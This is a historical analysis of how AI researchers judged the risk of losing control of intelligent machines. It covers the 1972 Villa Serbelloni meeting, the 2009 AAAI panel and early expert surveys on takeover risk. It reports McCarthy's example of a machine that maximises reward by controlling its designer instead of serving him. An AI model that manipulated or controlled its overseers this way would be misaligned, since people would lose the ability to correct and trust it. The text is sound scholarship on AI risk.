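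At the end of the meeting, all the participants signed a conclusion, which the foundation received. They acknowledged that developments in computing and automation were already having "increasingly important social consequences", but held that machine intelligence needed more time before it would be "developed to any significant degree". The conclusion did not commit anyone to act.

The outline is far more alarming than the conclusion, but the two documents had different purposes. Green was listing things that might go wrong, and he attached no probabilities or dates in the passages that Powell quotes. Someone who thought that loss of control was a century away could have suggested it for the list and still signed the conclusion honestly. It would take the completed questionnaires, or letters in which a participant admitted that the conclusion understated his fears, to show that the men had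 toned down their real opinion for a funder.

### Was "too early" an honest answer?

Powell believes that several people connected with the meeting were disingenuous when they said the time wasn't right. She attributes to McCarthy the view that it was "too early to speculate", Balfour wrote that he wasn't sure the time had come for "any such exercise", and Olson noticed similar doubts in the group. Yet the participants spent the meeting forecasting dates, listing dangers and proposing countermeasures, so she looks for other reasons why they put the matter off. She points to the threat to Michie's funding and to McCarthy's faith that AI would help to solve the problems it created.

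Powell's inference depends on what was supposed to be too early. She allows that the men "may have thought it was too soon to act", and they could have believed that while still spending five days speculating. People can also explore a question for a week and honestly decide that they don't yet know enough to answer it.

The quotation "too early to speculate" has a doubtful source. Powell's footnote cites page 164 of Boden's book, the same page that contains the mistaken report that McCarthy was absent. In his letter to Michie, McCarthy proposed postponing only policy decisions. He wrote that policy on AI of human level or better "can wait till we know more about it", in the middle of two pages of speculation about what such machines would be like.

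### The threat to Michie's funding

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, whose grants had helped set up Michie's department, asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill to review British AI research. Lighthill thought that factory automation and computer studies of the brain had been useful, but that most of the work between these two areas aimed at building intelligent robots and had achieved little. He doubted whether AI was a valid field of research. According to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), an article by the Royal Society's modern records archivist, funding for basic AI research in Britain soon disappeared. Michie couldn't count on his own department for support. Gregory had left, the remaining researchers were competing for access to computers, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, the other co-founder, sided with Lighthill.

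The dates are compatible with Powell's theory. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) argues that the council steered Lighthill in its preferred direction in advance, citing the council's letter to Lighthill of 20 September 1971 and Lighthill's letter to Michie of 16 February 1972. Five days later, Michie wrote that Lighthill "should either (1) be for us, or (2) get with it." So the review began after Michie had drawn up his list of threats and before the meeting that also discussed benefits. Michie had to justify his laboratory, so he would have been glad of a list of benefits.

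Powell goes further and says that when Michie set the final agenda, he knew the report would soon move money away from his work. In June Michie certainly knew that he was under review, and he may have guessed the outcome, but he may not have read the report yet. Lighthill (1972) dated his text, *Artificial Intelligence*, July 1972, a month after the meeting, and Michie's paper "On first looking into Lighthill's 'Artificial Intelligence'" is from August.

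The funding threat explains the added benefits better than it explains the claim that it was too early. Lighthill had complained that AI had produced too little, and Michie conceded part of that case by signing a statement that machine intelligence was still a long way from significant development. If he had been thinking only of his grants, he would have done better to claim that powerful machines were coming soon and that Britain needed experts who understood the dangers. He might have meant the statement as a request for patience, though it was a clumsy way to make one.

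The British council could not have had much hold over the others either, because seven of the ten worked for American or Japanese universities and companies. Powell notes that government money for basic research was also getting scarcer in the United States, which may have made some of them cautious, but she doesn't cite a letter in which any of them mentioned it. Her wording is also more careful in the body of the paper than in the abstract. She writes that the Lighthill review "might have influenced" Michie's priorities, and that only further research can show how money and faith in AI combined in each man's case.

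### What McCarthy told Michie

McCarthy wrote down his opinion before he went, so there is no need to guess at his motives from circumstances. On 21 April 1972 he sent Michie eleven numbered points under the words "The line I would take at Serbelloni is as follows" (McCarthy 1972). Powell quotes the same text as McCarthy's planned speech. A copy in McCarthy's computer files is dated 16 May 1972, so he didn't tidy up his position after the event.

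McCarthy began by saying that it was probably possible to make programs more intelligent than humans in every way. Nobody knew how long this would take, because the necessary discoveries hadn't been made, and it might be five years or five hundred. He didn't expect people and robots to live as equals, since a machine that matched a person would far outdo one as soon as the next generation of computers arrived. This idea is close to Good's intelligence explosion, but McCarthy attributed the jump to faster hardware, not to machines designing their successors.

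McCarthy then said he wasn't alarmed because machines wouldn't want freedom or power unless someone deliberately programmed them to imitate human motives. He thought it would be easier and better to build machines that tell people how to reach their goals. With suitable safeguards, he said, people would understand what would happen if they followed a computer's advice, and they would understand the effects of their policies better than they did without AI.

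But he made an exception for systems that improve themselves without any human understanding the improvements, which some researchers hoped to build. Building one, he wrote, "may be dangerous if done without precautions and understanding." In his example, a designer rewards a machine by pressing a button and programs it to get as many presses as possible. It may be easier for the machine to do this by "controlling him than by catering to his whims". He added that existing attempts were "too primitive to be dangerous".

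McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, describes control risk clearly in this private letter. He argues overall against worrying yet, although the description could suggest hidden concern if quoted alone. He thought the dangerous approach was less likely to succeed than his own, which was to understand intelligence first and then program it, and that there would be time to take precautions. He had little reason to hide any worry from Michie, and he was frank enough to tell the organiser of a conference that he doubted its usefulness.

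He took the same position a year later in *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), a memorandum for a meeting about AI and its support by ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. He wrote that people could keep AI from "getting out of hand" if they wanted to. He considered AI less dangerous in this respect than nuclear or biological technology, because nobody would gain from an uncontrollable AI, even in a conflict. The main danger, he thought, was "its successful use by the bad guys". He said that little could or should be done about control at present, because the methods would have to come from a better understanding of intelligence.

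McCarthy had a reason to reassure these readers, and he left out the machine that learns to control its designer. But in the same memorandum he called progress in AI theory "disappointingly slow" and said that much current work was misdirected, so he was willing to tell the people who discussed AI's funding unwelcome things about the field.

His reasoning has flaws. His 1972 letter had already described how someone could build an uncontrollable machine by accident, even though nobody wants one. He also proposed in the letter that one of the first questions to put to an intelligent system should be what would follow from the various policies for its use. That works only if people can already trust its answers, which they could not do if it had learned to manipulate its designer.

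Powell also argues that McCarthy's confidence in what AI would one day do for policy was itself speculation, at a time when the field had few clear successes, and that he used it as grounds for leaving the dangers until later. This criticism is fair, and it shows that McCarthy applied a lower standard to hopeful predictions than to worrying ones, as people often do without noticing. Calling him disingenuous would require showing that he didn't believe what he said, and the letter and the memorandum both suggest that he did. He is best described as sincerely sceptical that the problem was urgent, while openly accepting that it could become real.

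### Why nobody came back

After the meeting, Michie applied for £4,000 to spend two years studying the social implications of machine intelligence with the same group and new witnesses on education and politics, which he admitted they had treated superficially at the villa. Balfour advised against it and wrote that there "seemed rather little support" from the others. Michie then tried to hold another conference at Spetsai in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he failed to find enough money or participants. He raised the subject at a machine intelligence workshop in Leningrad in 1977, and he also proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh that included the social aspects of AI.

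Researchers could have turned Michie down because they were afraid to be associated with the topic or because they found it dull, and the refusals alone don't show which. But Michie was offering another small private gathering, on a Greek island, to men who had already attended one and signed its conclusion, so going again would have added little risk. Michie also had more to fear from his funders than anyone else at the villa, yet he was the one who kept asking. If fear of losing grants had held people back, he would more likely have been the reluctant one.

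Powell attributes the failure to AI researchers' lack of interest, relying largely on Michie's correspondence with Balfour, the banker. The letters are second-hand evidence of what the other researchers thought, but both men were writing at the time, and Michie's frustration is clear in his. He partly gave up on his colleagues and looked for what he called "broadening influences". He invited the Oxford historian Michael Hurst and the Labour politician Shirley Williams to Spetsai, and separated the planned conference from the regular machine intelligence workshop to make room for such people.

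Even Michie thought the research should go ahead. He also thought the dangers deserved study, and he said both openly. When Weizenbaum attacked the field in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Michie accused him of "demagogy" and said he believed that science and technology were, on balance, forces for good.

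## The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

The AI field's nearest thing to an official statement on control risk came in August 2009 from a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and the society's president from 2007 to 2009, convened the panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University.

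Control risk was one of the panel's main subjects. AAAI's terms of reference asked members to review and respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences", citing I. J. Good on the intelligence explosion and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, on the singularity. AAAI also asked when machines might reach or surpass "human-level" abilities, and whether researchers needed guidelines or policies to constrain what autonomous systems do. Michie's ten guests had covered much of this at Villa Serbelloni in 1972, but they wrote for a charity, while the AAAI panel was larger and meant from the start to publish.

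### The members and their meeting

AAAI lists 25 participants, including the two chairs. Four (Barbara Grosz, David Waltz, Tom Mitchell and Alan Mackworth) had been AAAI president before Horvitz, and three (Manuela Veloso, Thomas Dietterich and Selman) became president later. The participants also included Sebastian Thrun, who had led the team whose driverless car won a desert race in 2005, and Andrew Ng, who later became one of the sceptics journalists quoted most.

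The panelists knew the state of the art as well as anyone, but they were leaders of the field, not a random sample of it, and had more reason than most to protect its reputation. If the field had at least 1,200 members, the panel made up at most about 2 percent of it. The panel also left out most of the people who had thought hardest about machines and ethics. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who kept a blog on how to build machines that make moral decisions, remarked there in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that nobody from the machine ethics community had taken part. Steve Omohundro and Shane Legg, who had both published warnings the year before, weren't on the panel either. Scott Alexander's later list of concerned researchers has ten names besides Turing and Good, and only one of them, David McAllester, was on the panel. But open concern was so rare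 that 25 researchers drawn at random would probably have included no more than one of them.

The panel divided into three subgroups. McAllester chaired "Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines". Milind Tambe chaired a subgroup on the nature and timing of disruptive advances, and Waltz chaired one on ethics and law. After several months of email and phone calls, 19 of the 25 met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Horvitz and Selman chose it partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms.

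On 15 July the chairs moderated a public briefing at a large AI conference in Pasadena. The conference programme, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), names six panellists, including Tambe and Waltz but not McAllester. McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, was therefore the only subgroup chair who didn't present. He may not have gone to Pasadena.

### What Horvitz and Selman wrote

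The chairs published their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the following month. It described "overall skepticism" about the prospect of an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity", and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems.

Horvitz and Selman wrote that members nevertheless shared a sense that more research would be valuable on understanding and verifying the range of things a complex system might do, so as to minimise unexpected outcomes. Verifying a system here means establishing in advance that its behaviour will stay within certain limits. Green's outline of the 1972 discussion had included almost the same remedy. Some panellists also wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish the forms it might take. Horvitz and Selman expected this work to improve understanding of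 how likely each form was and what risks it carried.

They then reported the group's advice that scientists should tell the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explain the reasons for their own "overall comfort", and redirect attention to problems that were closer and easier to act on.

The panel's research proposals weakened the case for its advice to reassure the public. Researchers can consistently think an event improbable and want a better estimate. But if they had yet to settle what an intelligence explosion was, or how likely each version of it might be, the panel had a weak basis for assuring anyone that the chance was low. A member of the public who received only the proposed message would have learned that scientists were comfortable, but not that some of them wanted to study the question because they didn't know the answer.

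It is also unclear exactly what the panel was denying. Horvitz and Selman gave no probabilities, dates or count of opinions. The phrase "human-level" is in the terms of reference but not in the interim report. A panellist who thought an intelligence explosion unlikely before 2030 and one who thought it impossible could both have agreed that the likelihood was low. The chairs also didn't separate doubts that such machines would ever exist from doubts that they would be dangerous. They mostly discussed a package of "radical" views, ranging from Ray Kurzweil's utopia to films about robot uprisings. Few computer scientists would have hesitated to call themselves sceptical of that package. Members had seen more careful versions of the idea when they reviewed earlier writings on the intelligence explosion, but the chairs answered none of the arguments in those writings.

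AAAI had asked when machines might reach human abilities, but the chairs published no answer. In July the second subgroup's subject was still the nature and timing of disruptive advances. In August its findings appeared under the heading "Shorter-Term Challenges" and covered privacy, cooperation between people and machines, and the use of AI by criminals and hostile governments. The change may have a mundane explanation, such as that the members found these problems easier to work on.

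That subgroup considered malware that would use AI to study people at length and then act against them in secret. Horvitz and Selman wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet used AI this way, but they still recommended investing in defences before any evidence of such crimes appeared. The panel therefore didn't object in principle to preparing for dangers that hadn't materialised, and it presumably took crime more seriously because criminals already existed.

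The chairs came closest to explaining the scientists' comfort when they remarked on the pace of research. They pointed out that the biologists of 1975 had just gained the ability to modify genes and had halted some of their own experiments, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. McCarthy had made the same complaint in 1973. This disappointment gave AI researchers an honest reason to doubt that they would soon lose control of the technology.

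### The final report

The 2009 text was meant to be temporary. Horvitz and Selman had talked of producing something as crisp and readable as the biologists' report of 1975, for scientists and the public. Three years later, *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012) reprinted the text in the collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, and it still included the statement that the final report had not been issued.

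The panel's final report seems never to have been published. In 2026 AAAI's page on the panel had the chairs' report, the slides from Pasadena and a newspaper article. Horvitz's website has a copy of another AAAI page, *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, which lists no final report either. Microsoft's entry for the study, Horvitz and Selman's *Asilomar Study on Long-Term AI Features* (presumably a slip for "Futures"), mentions only "highlights". Horvitz's term as president ended in 2009, and the project may have lost momentum then.

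The scientists' reasons for feeling comfortable apparently never became public either, so outsiders can't tell whether the members had studied the case for concern and found a flaw in it, or had just found it far-fetched. The explanation that most researchers had never examined the question can't fully apply to people who had spent months on a panel about it, though it may well describe some of them before Horvitz invited them.

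The 2012 reprint came with two short replies. Itamar Arel, who worked on machine learning, thought the panel was wrong. He argued that a breakthrough might come fairly soon from methods inspired by the brain, including "deep machine learning", and that dismissing human-level machines could turn out to be "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Though he criticised the panel, he took its scepticism to be genuine and attributed it to "disappointment and frustration" that the breakthrough hadn't come yet. Vinge, who had done more than anyone except Kurzweil to make the singularity famous, mostly picked out points he agreed with. He saw no need for lone voices to raise the alarm about it, since more and more people would be working on the matter anyway, "mostly for happy reasons".

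### McAllester's dissent

A reader of the interim report asked McAllester whether there had been any progress in sharing the rationale, and posted his answer online with his permission. McAllester confirmed that "many people" had supported the wording, but he himself was unwilling to rule out an "AI chain reaction" within a few decades.

He used "chain reaction" to mean an intelligence explosion, in which a computer improves itself, the better version does the same, and so on. Although he chaired the subgroup on control, he therefore disagreed with the most quotable advice in its part of the report.

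McAllester's next sentence in the email was "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen." In the email he disagreed about likelihood and didn't mention danger, though it reads like a worried man's dissent if the quotation stops before that sentence.

McAllester did share his opinion publicly elsewhere around the time of the interim report. On 31 July 2009, shortly before the report came out, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described on his blog a chat with McAllester. As quoted by Slate Star Codex, McAllester declined to name a year for the singularity but thought it might come within about twenty years and was sure that it would come eventually. His remark about an "incredibly dangerous scenario", which Slate Star Codex left undated, appeared in the *Pittsburgh Tribune-Review* on 2 November 2009, within three months of the report. He also told the newspaper that the singularity had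 a 10 percent chance of arriving within 25 years and a 90 percent chance within 75.

The chairs' wording could cover very different views because the report gave no time frame. A one-in-ten chance by 2034 is a "low likelihood" in the ordinary sense, and McAllester could nearly have agreed with the chairs' sentence for that period, but a nine-in-ten chance by 2084 is high. He and the sceptics may have differed only a little about the next two decades and enormously about the rest of the century, and readers had no way to know. Not everyone would share the panel's "comfort" at even a one-in-ten chance of something incredibly dangerous.

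McAllester kept to this position. In August 2014 he wrote on his blog that it was prudent to consider friendly AI because nobody could predict when human-level AI would come, and he cited McCarthy's old range of five to five hundred years. In 2015 he told the *New Yorker* that he was uncomfortable claiming 99 percent certainty that people were safe for fifty years, because it felt like "hubris".

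His dissent was missing from a summary, but he never hid it. Under his own name he told a blogger before the report appeared and a newspaper afterwards. It did his standing in the society no visible harm, since AAAI gave him its Classic Paper Award in 2010. (The award honours old papers, so the judges had no particular reason to care what he thought of the singularity.)

### Horvitz and Mitchell in the press

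The *New York Times* reported on the panel on 25 July 2009 under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", which was more dramatic than the panel's findings. In extracts quoted in a blog post from the same day, *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009), the reporter John Markoff wrote that the scientists had paid particular attention to criminals who might exploit AI and had discussed threats to jobs.

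Horvitz told Markoff that computer scientists had to respond to the notions of superintelligent machines and of AI systems run amok. He could have meant that they should calm a false alarm or deal with a real problem. The advice on outreach that he published a few weeks later suggests he meant at least partly the first. But he wasn't trying to keep the subject quiet. Markoff commented under the blog post that he had learned the history of the singularity from his interview with Horvitz. Markoff's article traces the idea to Good's 1965 argument, so Horvitz, AAAI's president, had apparently given a national newspaper the original case for an intelligence explosion.

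Markoff also spoke to Tom Mitchell, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon and a former AAAI president, who said the February meeting had changed his thinking. Mitchell had arrived very optimistic about AI, believing that Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who had warned about the dangers of new technology, were "far off" in their predictions. He left wanting to be more outspoken, particularly about the vast amounts of data organisations collect on people's private lives.

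Mitchell's opinion clearly shifted during a closed meeting. If Markoff quoted him accurately, he had not been hiding a worry before February 2009, even though he had already led the field's main society. Afterwards, he singled out only privacy as a concern. It is unclear from the extracts whether he also came to think more highly of Joy's and Kurzweil's predictions.

In 2011, Horvitz told NPR, the American public radio network, that he doubted the kind of virtual receptionist he was working on could ever lead to something that takes over the world. He compared the idea to a kite evolving into a 747 on its own. But he said this did not make the singularity ridiculous. He said there had been "a mix of views" and that he had "mixed feelings" himself.

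Horvitz gave two noticeably different descriptions within two years, "overall skepticism" and "a mix of views". The second may have referred to a wider circle than the panel. If it referred to the panel, the interim report made the panel sound more united than it was. His own mixed feelings are poor evidence of hidden concern, because he described them on national radio and they match what he and Selman published in 2009, which reported both skepticism about loss of control and a wish for more research. In 2014 he founded the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford to keep such questions under review.

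### Selman's slides

Selman looked back on the panel in January 2015 in a talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, at a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. His slides begin with a "change in perception". In 2009, he recalled, the prevailing view was that progress in AI deserved careful study, with "no high urgency for immediate action". The panel felt that warnings about risk, which came from outside AI, were too alarmist and perhaps over-hyped. Five years later, sentiment had changed among "a good fraction of AI researchers" because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically.

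Selman's main explanation was that machine perception had started to work after more than 50 years of trying. AI researchers had developed methods for reasoning, search and planning on the assumption that the machine would "somehow" be given information about its surroundings, but for the most part it was not. His example was Stanley, the 2005 car built by his fellow panellist Thrun, which he said drove around "blind". Once machines could see and hear, researchers could combine perception with decades of existing methods, which Selman guessed would be "a game changer".

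Selman also credited deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He noted that the field hadn't anticipated this success and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. The other causes he listed were data crowdsourced online and engineering teams at companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu, which worked on a scale the field had never seen.

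If he was right, the panelists were unworried largely because they expected slow progress, and they were proved wrong within about five years. That is an embarrassing mistake for experts to make about their own field, but it doesn't show that they were insincere.

Selman's account is a recollection and may be inaccurate. But he was speaking at a conference about making advanced AI safe, to people who would have been pleased to hear that the AAAI panel had been uneasy all along, so any distortion would most likely have exaggerated the panel's concern. He said instead that the panel had seen no urgency, which makes him more believable than a witness who remembers having been right.

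His slides softened the panel's position a little. They put careful study first and the lack of urgency second, whereas the 2009 report put scepticism first and added research as a qualification. He was also wrong that the warnings came from outside AI. Legg, Omohundro and McAllester were all AI researchers, and McAllester had sat on the panel. The mistake may reflect how the panel saw the issue. If its members thought of control risk as something futurists talked about, one colleague who took it seriously might not have changed that impression.

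By 2015, according to Selman, more researchers saw human-level AI approaching, but there was "no consensus on what should be done about this". He suggested safeguards to keep AI systems within acceptable boundaries, such as provable constraints on their behaviour. The panel had recommended research of this kind in 2009, when most of its members apparently thought the danger was remote.

### An honest majority or a smoothed summary

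The panel published no vote, and its 25 members didn't sign the interim report, unlike Michie's guests, who had signed their conclusion. "Overall skepticism" is the judgement of two chairs. The description would be fair if 24 members were sceptical and one wasn't, and defensible if the split was 17 to 8.

The chairs had a motive to play down disagreement. They wrote that some panellists sensed growing urgency among non-experts, and they cited Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name. A panel that wants to reassure the public will prefer a simple message, and it would not have been reassuring to report that the experts disagreed and that the chair of the relevant subgroup thought an intelligence explosion could happen within decades. The report did contain a hint of a split, since Horvitz and Selman attributed the proposal to study intelligence explosions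 to "some panelists". But they didn't tell readers that at least one member thought such an explosion likely.

There is better evidence that most members were sincere sceptics. McAllester disagreed with the wording and had nothing to gain by exaggerating support for it, yet he wrote that many people backed it. Selman also remembered the mood as sceptical, at a time when a different recollection would have been more welcome. Andrew Davison found similar scepticism among the roboticists he met in Berlin in 2011, at a gathering where nobody had a duty to reassure the public. The chairs probably reported the view of a real majority and left out that of a minority whose size is unknown.

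Hidden concern would require members who were worried but never objected to the talk of "comfort". McAllester objected publicly, and Horvitz publicly admitted to mixed feelings. Mitchell described a change at the meeting. Besides these three and Selman, the panel had 21 members, some of whom may have kept their worries to themselves. Several members signed the open letter of January 2015, but by then the change Selman described had already happened, so their signatures can't show what they thought at Asilomar.

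The report may have misled other researchers about one another's views, even if everyone on the panel was honest. Most of the field wasn't at Asilomar and could learn the panel's opinion only from the chairs' summary or the press. One person who later went looking for the document remembered it as stating, roughly, that some people see a risk from powerful AI but that there is no such risk. That version omitted both the call for research and the disagreement. A researcher who privately agreed with McAllester and knew the report only in this form could easily have concluded that no senior colleague agreed with him.

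## Polls and questionnaires before 2014

Anonymous polls come closest to showing what researchers privately believed. But only a few pollsters asked AI researchers about harm before 2014, and they recruited respondents in very different ways.

### Michie's poll of 1972

Donald Michie published the earliest of these polls in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (*Nature*, 23 February 1973), an article mostly about chess programs and robot planning. Near the end, he reported the opinions of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. According to Powell, Michie used the same questionnaire that he had given his guests at Villa Serbelloni.

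One question was about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

Michie doesn't say how many people skipped the question. If all 67 answered, about 33 saw more than a negligible risk. If only 40 answered, about 20 did, which is still three in ten of everyone he polled. Only a handful of researchers had raised the subject in print by then.

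Most of the 67 thought that human-level AI was a long way off. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) later gave the estimates from Michie's graph as percentages: 0 percent for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for longer. These add up to 62, so they are probably head counts. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, gives the number of respondents as 63 in its article *Michie and overoptimism*.

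If the figures are head counts, only 18 people, or 29 percent, expected human-level machines within twenty years. About half saw more than a negligible risk of takeover. If mostly the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth must have seen such a risk while expecting the machines to take fifty years or more, and could honestly have called the danger distant.

It is less clear how worried these people were. A takeover isn't necessarily a disaster, and Hans Moravec later looked forward to one. Most respondents also thought that achieving the goals of machine intelligence would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy. If Michie offered no option between "negligible" and "substantial", someone who put the risk at one in fifty had to choose one or the other.

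The sample is a bigger problem, because Michie doesn't say how he chose the 67, how many others he approached, or whether they gave their names. He based the article on lectures he gave in London in November 1972, but he doesn't say that he polled the audience. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says it is unclear whether he ran the poll, though the match with the villa questionnaire suggests that he did. If he chose mostly friends and colleagues, as he had for the villa, the sample probably leaned towards people willing to discuss the subject.

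Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) printed a table in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* that appears to repeat Michie's data rather than independently confirm it. AI Impacts credits the table to two of them, Firschein and Coles. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection of AI predictions listed it as a separate survey, apparently by accident.

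Firschein and colleagues surveyed AI experts using the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer in several rounds and see a summary of one another's answers in between. They asked when various AI products would reach the market and whether their effects would be desirable. Powell notes the paper's "strong mood of optimism" and that Michie made it the only preliminary reading for the course he proposed at Edinburgh.

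Michie published his result in one of the world's best-known scientific journals while his own funding was under threat, in an article whose first reference is to Lighthill's report. Any AI researcher who read to the last page learned that about half of the colleagues who answered saw more than a negligible risk of takeover. If researchers had been keeping quiet only because each thought the others were unworried, the result should have encouraged some of them to speak. Yet over the next few years Michie tried and failed to gather his colleagues for another conference on the subject. Perhaps few of them read that far, or those who ticked "substantial" didn't feel strongly about it.

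### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Forty years later, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom carried out a much better documented survey. In 2012 and 2013 they sent an online questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups:

- people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, most of whom did no technical work
- people who had attended two conferences in Oxford in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for human-level AI
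- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers
- the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's academic search engine.

Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". They told respondents to assume that it would exist at some point and asked, "How positive or negative would be overall impact on humanity, in the long run?" Each respondent divided 100 percent among five answers, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

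| Group | Asked | Replied | Response rate | Average for "on balance bad" | Average for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | About 250 | 26 | 10% | 13% | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 13% | 8% |
| All | About 549 | 170 | 31% | 13% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom added the probabilities of the two bad outcomes and concluded that experts saw a 31 percent chance of a bad result. But more than two-thirds of the replies came from the conference groups, whose members had travelled to discuss this kind of subject. One of the Oxford conferences was about the impacts and risks of AGI. The total was 21 percent among the most-cited authors and 19 percent among the Greek researchers.

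The four groups gave similar answers for "on balance bad" and differed mainly over catastrophe, which the AGI group rated three times as likely as the most-cited authors did. Expectations about dates don't fully explain the gap. The median respondent from the philosophy conference expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2048, and the median most-cited author by 2050, yet the philosophy conference group's average for catastrophe was more than twice as high. Either studying the risk leads people to take it more seriously, or such conferences attract people who already do. If the first is true, the most-cited authors' 8 percent may be what researchers say before they have thought much about the risk.

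Many readers quoted only the combined figures. In a 2015 Slate Star Codex post, Scott Alexander used them to suggest that most AI researchers saw a good chance of having to worry about superintelligence within a generation, though he also warned that the sample might be biased. The combined median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040, the same as the AGI group's, while the other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050.

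The answers from the most-cited authors are the best evidence about the field's leaders. Müller and Bostrom describe this group as senior, older than the average academic and often American, much like the AAAI panel of 2009, which had publicly called an intelligence explosion unlikely. Under a promise of anonymity, the group gave a median 5 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching the human level. Leading researchers' private answers on a sudden takeoff therefore match the panel's public statement. Their median for a takeoff within thirty years, however, was 50 percent.

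Their answers on catastrophe are harder to reconcile with the panel's "overall comfort". Few engineers would be comfortable with a bridge that had an 8 percent chance of collapsing. But these authors also gave 60 percent to good outcomes, and people who expect a technology to turn out well may describe themselves as comfortable with it.

The 8 percent is also an average, so it doesn't show how many of the 29 authors were worried. All of them could have answered 8 percent, or two could have answered 100 percent, one 32 percent and the other 26 zero, and the average would be the same. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but the published averages can't show that even a quarter of the authors thought catastrophe a serious possibility.

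Some respondents may have feared a catastrophe without fearing a loss of control. Someone who expected governments to destroy one another with intelligent weapons would also have assigned a high probability to "extremely bad". The figures are therefore, if anything, too high as estimates of control risk.

### The people who didn't reply

Seventy-one of the hundred most-cited authors never answered the questionnaire, and so did about nine in ten of the Greek researchers. That leaves a lot of room for non-response bias. For the most-cited authors, the true average for all hundred is

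(0.29 × 8%) + (0.71 × *m*)

where *m* is the average that the other 71 would have given. If they would all have answered zero, the true average is 2.3 percent. If they agreed with those who replied, it is 8 percent, and if they would have answered 20 percent, it is 16.5 percent. A bigger survey wouldn't have fixed this. Had Müller and Bostrom written to a thousand authors and heard from 290, they would have had less random error but the same uncertainty about *m*.

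There is some reason to think that *m* was low. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher famous for his criticism of AI, had given a keynote at the 2011 conference. He told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," and said that any discussion of imminent superintelligence showed no understanding of the failure of all work in AI. Computer scientists who agreed with him may have ignored the email.

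Müller and Bostrom tried to get sceptics to respond. They coined a new term to avoid associating the questionnaire with believers in the singularity, and they urged people to answer "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise misguided. But they also said in their letter that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Sceptics could guess Bostrom's view from the title, and researchers who were worried about AI had a good reason to contribute.

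Müller and Bostrom also tried to find out what the majority who hadn't replied believed. They chose 28 of these people at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. Only three did. Two of the three were most-cited authors, and both expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group's average. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected it later, but acknowledged that the sample was very small. The three may also have had little in common with the 25 who still didn't respond, and Müller and Bostrom compared only the dates they predicted, not their views on harm.

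Fear of exposure could have had the opposite effect and kept worried researchers from replying. Everyone except the Greek researchers received a personal link, so Müller and Bostrom knew who had replied, and respondents had to trust them to keep the answers anonymous. But Bostrom was one of the academics least likely to think less of a colleague for worrying about AI, so the survey is more likely to have missed sceptics than frightened researchers.

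### Answers given under a name

If researchers were hiding their concern, they should have sounded less worried when they had to give their names. Two small conference polls allow a rough comparison. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a 2009 poll of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for researchers trying to build AGI. The poll included questions about harmful outcomes, and respondents weren't anonymous. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, they included six doctoral students and a patent attorney, and were probably highly selected for optimism about how soon AGI would arrive. Their opinions on harm are therefore a poor guide to those of the wider field.

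In 2011 Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg anonymously polled 35 people at another conference, with many of the same participants. Respondents often gave significant probability to both very good and very bad outcomes. Their median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2050. The people who gave their names in 2009 had chosen 2040 for an even chance of a machine passing the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to be taken for a human). Anonymity may have led respondents to give slightly later dates, since predicting that AGI will come soon is the safe answer at an AGI conference. But the questions differed, and a ten-year gap is small for groups of this size.

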